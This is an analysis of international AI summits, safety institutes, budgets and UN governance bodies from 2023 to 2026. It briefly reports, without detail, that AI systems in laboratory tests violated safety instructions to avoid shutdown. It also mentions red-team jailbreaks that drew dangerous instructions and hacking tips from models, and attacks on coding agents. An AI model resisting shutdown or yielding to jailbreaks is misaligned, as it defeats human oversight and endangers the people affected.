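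The Bletchley list is slightly unreliable because it predates the meeting. It includes New Zealand, which RNZ reported as absent, and omits Chile, which agreed to the declaration. The discrepancy is larger for Seoul, where the UK government's list names 20 governments but its *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) refers to representatives of 30 countries at the ministers' session.

Academic and civil-society bodies were the largest group at Bletchley, though more than half of them were universities, academies or research institutes. Among the independent groups, about seven, such as the Center for AI Safety, worked mainly on catastrophic risk. A similar number, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, worked on rights or accountability, so the focus on frontier risk did not keep critics out.

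The geographical imbalance was much greater. Of the 46 academic and civil-society bodies, only the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina came from Africa or Latin America. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Fewer countries joined Sunak's group on model testing than signed the declaration. The UK government lists ten countries that took part, along with the European Union and ten companies. China, Brazil, India and Indonesia are not on the list, and had agreed only to the declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) nevertheless wrote that all four had signed a joint commitment on testing before release, and gave this as one reason for calling the summit a "major diplomatic achievement".

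According to a French background note carried by IEU Monitoring (2025), more than a thousand guests from companies and civil society were expected in Paris. For New Delhi, the total attendance comes from *India AI Impact Summit 2026* by NeGD, India's digital agency, and the number of chief executives comes from StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet for Largest Global Meet on AI* (2026), published the week before.

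### The 111 newcomers at the United Nations

The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member by right, so no host chooses which governments may come. At its opening in Geneva, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. IT-Online describes developing countries as full participants in shaping the outcome, "not as observers".

Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that in November 2026 Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Berliner Zeitung reports the same figure. Taken literally, it cannot be right, because the UN has 193 members, and if about 118 countries took part in New Delhi, only about 75 can have stayed away. UNESCO's 193 members had also adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Guterres may have meant a narrower kind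 of discussion, such as talks on international AI governance.

Even with that correction, many governments that had no formal role at Bletchley had one in Geneva. The UN's rules explain this more than the topic does, since the UN would also have had to admit every member to a dialogue on frontier risk alone. Trade unions and campaign groups gained little, because they still need a government or the organisers to let them in.

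### Did wider topics bring wider influence?

Civil society was less well represented in Seoul than at Bletchley, even though leaders had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. If the focus on frontier risk had caused the exclusion at Bletchley, civil society should have gained influence as later hosts turned to other subjects. Academic and civil-society bodies outnumbered industry bodies at Bletchley, but in Seoul industry bodies outnumbered them two to one. Of the seven organisations behind the insiders' statement, only the Ada Lovelace Institute remained on the participant list. Kak had hoped for a different mix of participants in South Korea, but her own institute is not listed. The Seoul summit was smaller and partly virtual, which helps to explain why fewer organisations took part, but not why civil society's numbers fell so much more than those of companies.

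Many more people could attend in Paris. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes a large forum for researchers, artists, companies and civil society on the first day and a summit of heads of state and government on the second. More than 100 events took place around the summit, including a business day for companies and investors. Guests at the forum could make their case to officials, but the leaders met separately, and attending a side event gave nobody a say over the final statement.

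Some observers think companies gained influence as the summits moved away from safety. Nadesalingam argues in an opinion piece, *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, that academics lost their place while commercial power and spectacle grew. In the view of Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, the Paris and New Delhi summits both turned towards innovation and promoting national AI companies.

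New Delhi is the clearest test, because frontier risk had almost disappeared from the agenda and people could attend without an invitation for the first time. Yet Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had signed the insiders' statement at Bletchley, said the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the major technology companies attended. India had scheduled the leaders' plenary and a roundtable between Modi and chief executives for that day, 19 February. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

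Nelson also pointed out that the summit coincided with the Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes an attendee who saw almost no Chinese participation. If the dates were the reason, scheduling kept people away regardless of the agenda.

Alanoca and Okolo report that side events have become a more established venue for people the official agenda leaves out. Their examples include a symposium on public participation in AI research and a gathering on AI safety. Both ethics and safety researchers were sidelined in New Delhi, so the summit cannot simply have favored one group at the other's expense.

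These accounts come from critics, and Okolo had also signed the insiders' statement in 2023, so they may partly reflect a long-standing distrust of the companies. But the Indian programme fits their description of the fourth day. The critics also found the same problem outside the series, at the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, which promotes AI for social purposes. Almost half of the previous year's speakers there came from technology companies.

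Companies could therefore dominate an AI meeting even without a focus on frontier risk. They also have money to invest, products that governments want and staff who can travel. Hosts seeking investment, such as France and India, had reason to welcome chief executives whatever the topic.

The later summits weaken the claim that the focus on frontier risk kept unions out, because they make it doubtful that a broader summit would have invited them. The focus probably did determine which companies and researchers received the most attention, and it gave the organisers a respectable reason to rely on a few developers. In New Delhi, investment and national ambition could justify the same reliance.

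Governments fared better than civil society, since far more of them took part in Paris and New Delhi than at Bletchley. The broader agenda may have helped, because the later hosts wanted broad support for it, but they also organised much larger events.

### The case for small meetings

Small meetings can move quickly. Leaders of eight countries and executives of seven companies attended Macron's meeting in November 2026. According to ABC Color, the signatories of the Paris Call agreed there to publish model evaluation results, except for sensitive details, in standard formats and in a shared public repository. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that after the much larger Paris summit of 2025, some European officials were frustrated by the lack of tangible results and were considering asking for no more summits.

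Privacy may also make people more candid. An executive who learns that a model's safeguards failed in testing may tell a few ministers, but is unlikely to tell an audience that includes investors and competitors. However, outsiders cannot check whether anyone was candid, and closed meetings suit lobbying just as well. The repository would partly answer this objection, because companies could discuss a failure privately while other researchers could still see many of the results.

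The strongest reason for inviting developers, that they know their models and can change them, explains only part of the guest list at Bletchley. Only ten companies joined the meeting on testing, while another thirty industry bodies attended the wider summit, including Salesforce, Sony and the trade association techUK. Space was limited, but Britain could have given two or three of those thirty places to unions and still kept every frontier developer in the testing group.

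*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* suggests combining open discussions among many groups with closed negotiations between governments, somewhat as the UN climate conferences do. Outsiders would have real influence only if the open discussions came early enough to affect the draft. Alanoca and Okolo also want civil society to help design the agenda for Geneva, and ask for financial support for participants, since visas and the city's high prices could keep many of them away.

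On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted a meeting on AI safety in Bridgetown that was small compared with the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* put expected attendance at about 150, while Berliner Zeitung, citing the UN, put the number above 250. The guest list included industry leaders and the heads of AI safety institutes, as it might have at Bletchley, but the programme also had a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

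Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the Bridgetown meeting that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model it had bought. The Bletchley Declaration contains neither demand. With a small island state as co-host, the meeting raised different questions about frontier AI. Its influence on rules is still uncertain, because the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal.

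## Money, staff and institutions: what was built for frontier safety and what for other priorities

If frontier safety has taken resources from other priorities, the loss should be easier to trace in budgets than in speeches, because an institute that tests AI models needs money and staff every year, while a declaration costs governments very little after a summit. Governments used the summits to set up testing institutes, link them in a network and commission the International AI Safety Report. They and the United Nations also announced funds and programmes for development and public-interest AI, some with much larger targets.

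Announcements often mix money that has been pledged, committed and spent. A government *pledges* money by promising it in public, *commits* it by assigning it to a programme in a budget or grant, and *spends* it by paying it out. A government may commit less than it pledged, and a ministry may not spend its whole budget.

### Britain's institute and its change of name

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says it tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about new risks, and researches ways to make models safer. It has more than 100 technical staff. It also funds outside research, and by February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for a programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably behave as intended.

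The institute's own budget was £66 million in 2025/26. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to give it £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. Over the same period DSIT planned £558 million for the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain Britain's standards for quantities such as mass and time. In October 2026 the finance minister, John Healey, promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money covers the same four years, the planned annual budget will rise by half, from £60 million to £90 million.

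The institute's place in government is less settled. Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 and began to set up a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. He expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, or three generations of frontier models by his reckoning. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a briefing from the institute's directors dated 30 November, appeared on a web page that still placed the institute within DSIT.

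The government narrowed the institute's remit when it changed the name in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris summit. The institute would concentrate on national security and crime, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) by ADS, a trade body for the defence and aerospace industries. The government also said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, although in 2023 it had planned for the institute to study bias, which is a present harm.

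The institute's remit still included loss of control. In a letter to Parliament, DSIT's minister cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In his statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle also tied the institute to economic growth, presenting reducing AI's risks as a condition for the prosperity the government hoped AI would bring.

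Work on frontier risk may have displaced work on bias, because a researcher auditing a model for bias has less time to test it for cyberattack risks. But the government could have paid for both. It probably also wanted to avoid a dispute with the new American administration over "censorship", in which case the institute might have dropped bias even with twice the budget.

### What an institute does with a model

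Companies give the British institute some models to test before release, while the American centre gets access through voluntary agreements. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so testers need no permission for them. The American centre assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

The testers then choose a danger and write tasks that would reveal it. To study cyberattacks, for example, they might build a copy of a company's network and ask the model to steal a password file from it. They record how often the model succeeds and how much help it needs.

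Testers have to examine every step an AI agent takes, because the final result can be misleading. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would miss it if the agent had paid with another customer's card.

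A separate "red team" tries to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the British red team pressed one model until it gave step-by-step instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. The team, led by Xander Davies, took about six hours to get hacking tips from the then-newest version of ChatGPT. It sends such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

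The AI Security Institute cannot order a company to fix anything or delay a release. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give it binding powers. The minister's answer described a research body that studies cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Part of this work concerns present harms, since criminals already use AI. The institute also studies how AI systems could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. The cyber tests matter even to people who may never use a frontier model. On 30 November Burnham disclosed that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The government had taken some services offline, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the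 world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The tests miss harms that do not depend on what a leading model can do. For example, a bank may use a small statistical program, trained on its own past decisions, to decide on loans. If those decisions were biased, the program will probably repeat the bias. An inspector would need the bank's records to find it, since testing ChatGPT would not reveal it. Similarly, an inspector would need the contracts of workers who label training data, not access to the finished model, to show that they are poorly paid.

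### The American centre

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Under President Biden, it was meant to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported.

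Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes Trump's order that agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence". The order led to the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. Its listed tasks do not include bias, privacy or working conditions. In March 2026 NIST (2026) put the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas, so frontier safety is only part of its work.

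The centre's budget is small. For 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Associated Press put the $10 million at about one eighth of the British institute's budget. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

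By November, the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. In April, the administration had hired and dismissed one director within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was now acting director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, and that this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Critics made a similar argument about Bletchley. But the American government gave frontier testing little money and weak leadership, so it has hardly built up frontier safety at the expense of work on present harms. It gave less prominence to reliability and transparency for other reasons,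 mainly to avoid regulation and win a race with China.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America.

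The members have since replaced "safety" in this name too. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members compare testing methods, and after a meeting in Seoul they published a document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

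Shared testing methods are useful because companies release the same model in many countries and languages. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous question in English might let it through in Swahili. If Kenyan and British testers use the same tasks and scoring, they can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or from the way they tested it.

Britain wants to extend this cooperation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered his institute's expertise to other countries and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The institute is also to publish details of proposed international standards. These are large new duties for a body of its size and could leave its staff less time for its own tests unless the extra £120 million pays for more people.

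### The International AI Safety Report

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Much of the report concerns present harms, as its chapters on risk show.

| Kind of risk | Subjects with their own section in January 2025 | Subjects with their own section in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
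| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Effects on society | Jobs; the global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

In the 2026 edition, three of the eight sections (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control) deal with frontier risk in the strict sense. The other five cover problems that already affect people, such as fraud, deepfakes, unreliable answers and lost jobs. People who know the report only by its title may therefore underestimate how much of it covers present harms.

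However, frontier risk had only three of 13 sections a year earlier. The number of sections on it didn't change, but its share rose from 23% to 38% because the 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global research divide. That edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Unequal access no longer has its own section, but the edition still covers it, estimating that more than half the population uses AI in some countries but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

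The omission is a real loss for readers who rely on the report for evidence about bias. But the United Nations was setting up a 40-member scientific panel on AI at the time, with a wider remit. Policymakers may lose little if that panel takes up the missing subjects. Otherwise, the Bletchley governments will have been wrong, in this case, to assume that others would cover present harms.

### Money for access, skills and public-interest AI

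At Bletchley, Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, an early pledge of money for development. The programme was larger than the British institute's annual budget, though several donors shared the cost.

The Paris summit produced Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. It supports open data, open tools and ways of holding AI systems to account, so it serves both development priorities and work on present harms. Its founders, which included the French government, foundations and technology companies, announced $400 million at the launch and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years.

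The United Nations has the largest target. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, member states asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to finance capacity-building. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists that task as completed. The resulting report sets out voluntary options, so no state would owe a fixed contribution.

The UN Secretary-General's report on AI capacity building sorts countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop advanced models. A Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion could lift a group of countries from the lowest level to the next in two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. These countries would gain a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy.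 A country at the lowest level might, for example, train its first public-sector AI team, rent computing time and collect recordings in its main languages.

Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money. According to the United Nations, António Guterres also proposed computing credits, shared regional centres and concessional finance, meaning loans on easier terms than the market offers, such as those development banks make to poorer countries.

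In New Delhi, Guterres named $3 billion, the upper figure, as the fund's target. He called it less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In November 2026 the fund still had no named donors.

### Comparing the sums

The dollar figures for British programmes are approximate. They use a rate of about $1.33 to the pound, which is implied by the Associated Press's comparison of the two institutes.

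| Programme | Main purpose | Amount | In dollars | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | Frontier safety | £66 million | $88 million | Committed |
| AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Frontier safety | £240 million | $320 million | Planned budget |
| Addition to the AI Security Institute, October 2026 | Frontier safety | £120 million | $160 million | Announced in a budget |
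| American centre, 2026 | Security testing, standards and competition | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Committed |
| Responsible AI in Africa, 2023 | Development | £80 million | $107 million | Pledged |
| Current AI, 2025 | Public-interest AI | $400 million | $400 million | Announced by founders |
| Current AI's five-year goal | Public-interest AI | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Target |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Development | $3 billion | $3 billion | Proposed, without named donors |

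All these figures are plans or promises, so actual spending may be lower. The planned programmes for other priorities are much larger. The UN target alone is more than five times the British institute's planned five-year funding, including the October addition. But funding for frontier safety is more dependable. The British institute can hire staff with its budget, while a ministry in a poorer country would have to rely on a fund that does not exist yet.

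All of these sums are small next to private investment. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. The UN target is 0.6% of that. The British institute's planned budget, about $7 million a month, comes to less than 0.02% of it over a year.

### Would other priorities have received the money?

Britain's institute gets £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, or 12%, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £2 billion also covers a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. Without the institute, the government might well have spent the £240 million on computers or companies, which would have done little for victims of biased software or for poorer countries.

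The Budget of October 2026 increased total funding. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security in a package of over £700 million. The trade association describes the security money as new, unlike the existing money that the government repackaged for quantum technology. techUK isn't neutral, because it had asked for more funding for the institute, but it had little reason to present transferred money as new. The package also included £23 million for an institute that studies AI's effects on the economy. Frontier safety and research on jobs therefore both gained, although the Treasury could have divided the new money differently.

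Britain's development aid comes from a separate budget. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. The cut may reduce aid for AI skills, but the money did not go to frontier safety.

In the United States, the two kinds of work are more closely linked because both draw on NIST's AI funding. If NIST spends exactly the $55 million that Congress requires, every dollar for the centre leaves one less for the agency's other AI research. The $10 million limit on the centre still leaves that research at least $45 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to Congress requesting full funding for all of NIST's AI work, which would ease the competition.

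The safety institutes are also too small to explain why the UN fund is empty. Even if Britain and the United States closed theirs and gave the fund everything they had planned to spend, about $90 million a year before the October addition, it would take 33 years to reach its $3 billion target. If all ten members of the network spent as much as Britain, the total would be $800 million a year and the fund would reach its target in less than four years. But that assumption is far too high, since the United States planned to spend much less than Britain.

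Staff are scarcer than money, because few people can test frontier models well. The British institute recruits its technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and Davies chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. His choice deprived an AI company of a possible employee, but if a university researcher gave up work on fairness to join, work on present harms would lose a researcher. The renaming in 2025 may also have moved staff within the institute away from work on bias, but the government did not say how many had been doing that work, so the size of any loss is unknown.

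Computing time is a more likely source of conflict. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. When a machine is full, a university team training a speech model for a minority language may have to wait while the institute runs its tests. That delay would meet all three conditions for crowding out if the team would otherwise have been using the machine. The planned expansion should make such delays rarer. Records of who waited and for how long would show whether they matter.

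Gifts from AI companies could become another shared resource. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. Guterres hopes that computing credits will help finance capacity-building in poorer countries. The companies can issue more credits without taking any from the lab, but each credit uses computing capacity they could sell, so there is probably a limit to how many they will give.

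## Did other rules and negotiations lose ground?

Governments adopted several laws and agreements on present harms and development within two years of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. If the focus on frontier risk had displaced other cooperation, there should have been fewer or weaker ones. Most of these texts have little legal force, though, and the EU has postponed part of the strongest one.

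### What governments agreed after Bletchley

In December 2023, five weeks after the summit, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on the AI Act, a binding law that entered into force the following August. Most of it concerns present harms. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits. A smaller part sets duties for developers of general-purpose models.

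The United Nations turned to development in its resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the United States proposed and the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Members resolved to bridge AI divides between and within countries. Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that they also called for respect for human rights in the design and use of AI, and that more than 120 states besides the United States backed the text.

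The draft put before the UN General Assembly lists 55 sponsors, including 19 of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the Bletchley governments were promoting a text about development less than five months after promising to work on frontier risk. The American representative spoke of AI's "existential challenges" when introducing the draft, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

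On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, led by China. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that it had more than 140 sponsors and American support. States called for knowledge sharing, help for developing countries and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a chip design or a model can refuse to share it. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and governments can legally do nothing about them.

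In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted the AI treaty whose negotiation Britain and other countries had welcomed at Bletchley. Britain, the United States and the EU signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on the day it opened for signature that September. If a welfare office uses a program to assess claims, a state that has ratified the convention must ensure that the program respects human rights and that claimants have an effective way to complain.

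The convention has two large gaps. States need not apply it to national security, and they may use other measures for private companies instead of applying its detailed rules. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and did not have them by the end of 2025. Treaties often take years to enter into force, so the delay is weak evidence that a focus on frontier risk distracted parliaments.

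In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement without legal force, in which they promised to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. After several months of negotiation, they adopted a General Assembly resolution on the two bodies, like the Compact, without a vote. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how both bodies will work and limits them to non-military AI.

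| Agreed | Text | Main subject | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | EU AI Act | Present harms, with some duties for frontier developers | Binding law | Partly in application; duties for high-risk uses postponed |
| March 2024 | American-led UN resolution | Development, human rights and safe AI | Recommendation | Adopted |
| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Human rights and democracy | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Open for signature and ratification |
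| July 2024 | Chinese-led UN resolution | Capacity-building | Recommendation | Adopted |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Digital cooperation, including AI | Political agreement | Review due in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027 |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Scientific evidence and open discussion | Creates two UN bodies but no rules for AI | Both bodies at work |

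### What the dates rule out

International negotiations on subjects other than frontier risk sped up after Bletchley. From May 2019 to October 2023, governments produced five notable initiatives, or about one every eleven months: the OECD and G20 principles, the Global Partnership, the UNESCO recommendation and the Hiroshima code. In the 22 months from November 2023 to August 2025, they agreed another five (the table's rows, excluding the EU's own law), or about one every four months. The focus on frontier risk therefore did not halt other negotiations, and the Bletchley governments, which sponsored or signed many of the new texts, did not abandon them.

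The dates can't prove that other rules and negotiations lost nothing. ChatGPT had already made AI a pressing subject for governments, and without Bletchley they might have agreed seven texts, or left fewer gaps in the convention. Several of the texts were also well under way by November 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council of Europe had been negotiating its convention for more than a year. If the summit drew diplomats away from other work, the effect might come only later, when new negotiations failed to start.

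The two UN resolutions of 2024 are a somewhat better test, because a resolution takes months to prepare rather than years. Both passed while frontier risk still led the summit agenda. Governments agreed on fewer broad texts on other subjects after August 2025, but by then the summits had turned to investment and growth. If the focus on frontier risk had crowded out other agreements, there should have been fewer of them while it lasted than afterward, unless the effect took a year or more to appear.

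Counting texts also gives a vague resolution the same weight as a treaty. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found a "global governance deficit" despite all the existing principles, and noted that compliance often depended on goodwill. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) said that avenues for international cooperation were shrinking rapidly. Governments can write more texts while cooperating less, for instance by signing a resolution on sharing technology and then restricting its export.

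### The UN Scientific Panel's first report

The UN Scientific Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel had only three months to complete it, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the panel. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity.

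The web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists seven domains. The table gives one finding about each from the report's full text.

| Domain | A finding |
|---|---|
| Science and trajectories of AI | One study found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, and worked because a care network already existed |
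| Economy | Young American workers in exposed jobs lost ground, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment |
| Security, systems and environment | Attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures across 38 countries in one year |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | A machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
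| Governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but people rarely measure whether they work |

The Panel takes frontier risk seriously and warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel is less certain about biological weapons. It thinks AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but considers the extent of the danger poorly understood.

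The panel's members treat human rights and unequal access at similar length. They warn that poor transparency makes it hard for people to challenge decisions made with AI, and note that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Bengio leads both this panel and the International AI Safety Report, so a chair's concern about catastrophe evidently doesn't prevent a report from covering other issues at length.

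The Panel also examines five of the six subjects that lost their own sections in the International AI Safety Report in February 2026: bias, privacy, the environment, market concentration and the unequal capacity to develop AI. It mentions copyright only in passing. The British assumption that other bodies would address present harms was therefore mostly right in this case, though the coverage took more than two and a half years to appear and is still thin. For example, the Panel's members mainly record growing evidence that biased systems produce discriminatory outcomes, without estimating how common those outcomes are.

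A fuller report is due for the next Global Dialogue, and the Panel plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. Its members also criticise how governments discuss AI now, describing the summits, standards bodies and similar venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They suggest the UN as one place for a continuous discussion open to everyone. If they are right, it is a bigger problem that the summits start again with every new host than that they discuss frontier risk.

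### What the first Global Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so it could not have produced a treaty. Its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, and they alone answer for its contents. They saw four areas of emerging agreement:

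- AI could do much for sustainable development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires sustained investment;
- everyone must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

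The chairs' conclusions from the Dialogue include development and human rights but not frontier risk, although safe and trustworthy AI had been one of the four themes for discussion. In a session the United Nations transcribed, a participant recalled that António Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them.

The written submissions help to explain why. IT-Online reported that more than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent in their views beforehand, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. An intergovernmental forum was likely to reflect governments' priorities, so development is more likely to crowd out frontier risk there than the reverse.

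The agreement on human rights looks weaker in the governments' speeches. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human-rights law. The analysis concluded that states disagree on whether a rights-based approach is needed, and that access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

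This division is a more convincing reason for slow progress on present harms than a lack of time. A government that uses facial recognition to watch its citizens would have a motive to avoid a strong text on surveillance even if nobody had ever mentioned frontier AI. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder to reach.

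Most of the practical results were first steps. Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a capacity-building network, and pressed for his proposed AI fund and an initiative on environmental transparency. The UN also counted more than 350 commitments and initiatives in an online hub, but organisations submit these voluntarily, and some may have planned theirs anyway.

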